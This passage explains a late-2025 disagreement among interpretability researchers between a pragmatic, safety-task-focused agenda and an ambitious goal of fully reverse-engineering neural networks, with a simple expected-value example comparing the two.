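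In late 2025, interpretability researchers also disagreed openly about what to aim for. Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead, it would work directly on safety problems, measure progress on concrete tasks and try simple methods first. Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, citing circuits that were becoming simpler and more faithful as a sign of progress.

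These positions depend on how valuable success would be and whether it would come in time, as well as on the probability that networks are simple. Suppose complete understanding would be worth 100 units and has a 5% chance of success, while a practical project would be worth 5 units and has a 50% chance. The expected values are 5 and 2.5, so someone who thinks the ambitious programme will almost certainly fail could still reasonably choose it. Someone else could believe that short explanations exist but prefer practical work because they doubt anyone will find those explanations before powerful AI arrives.
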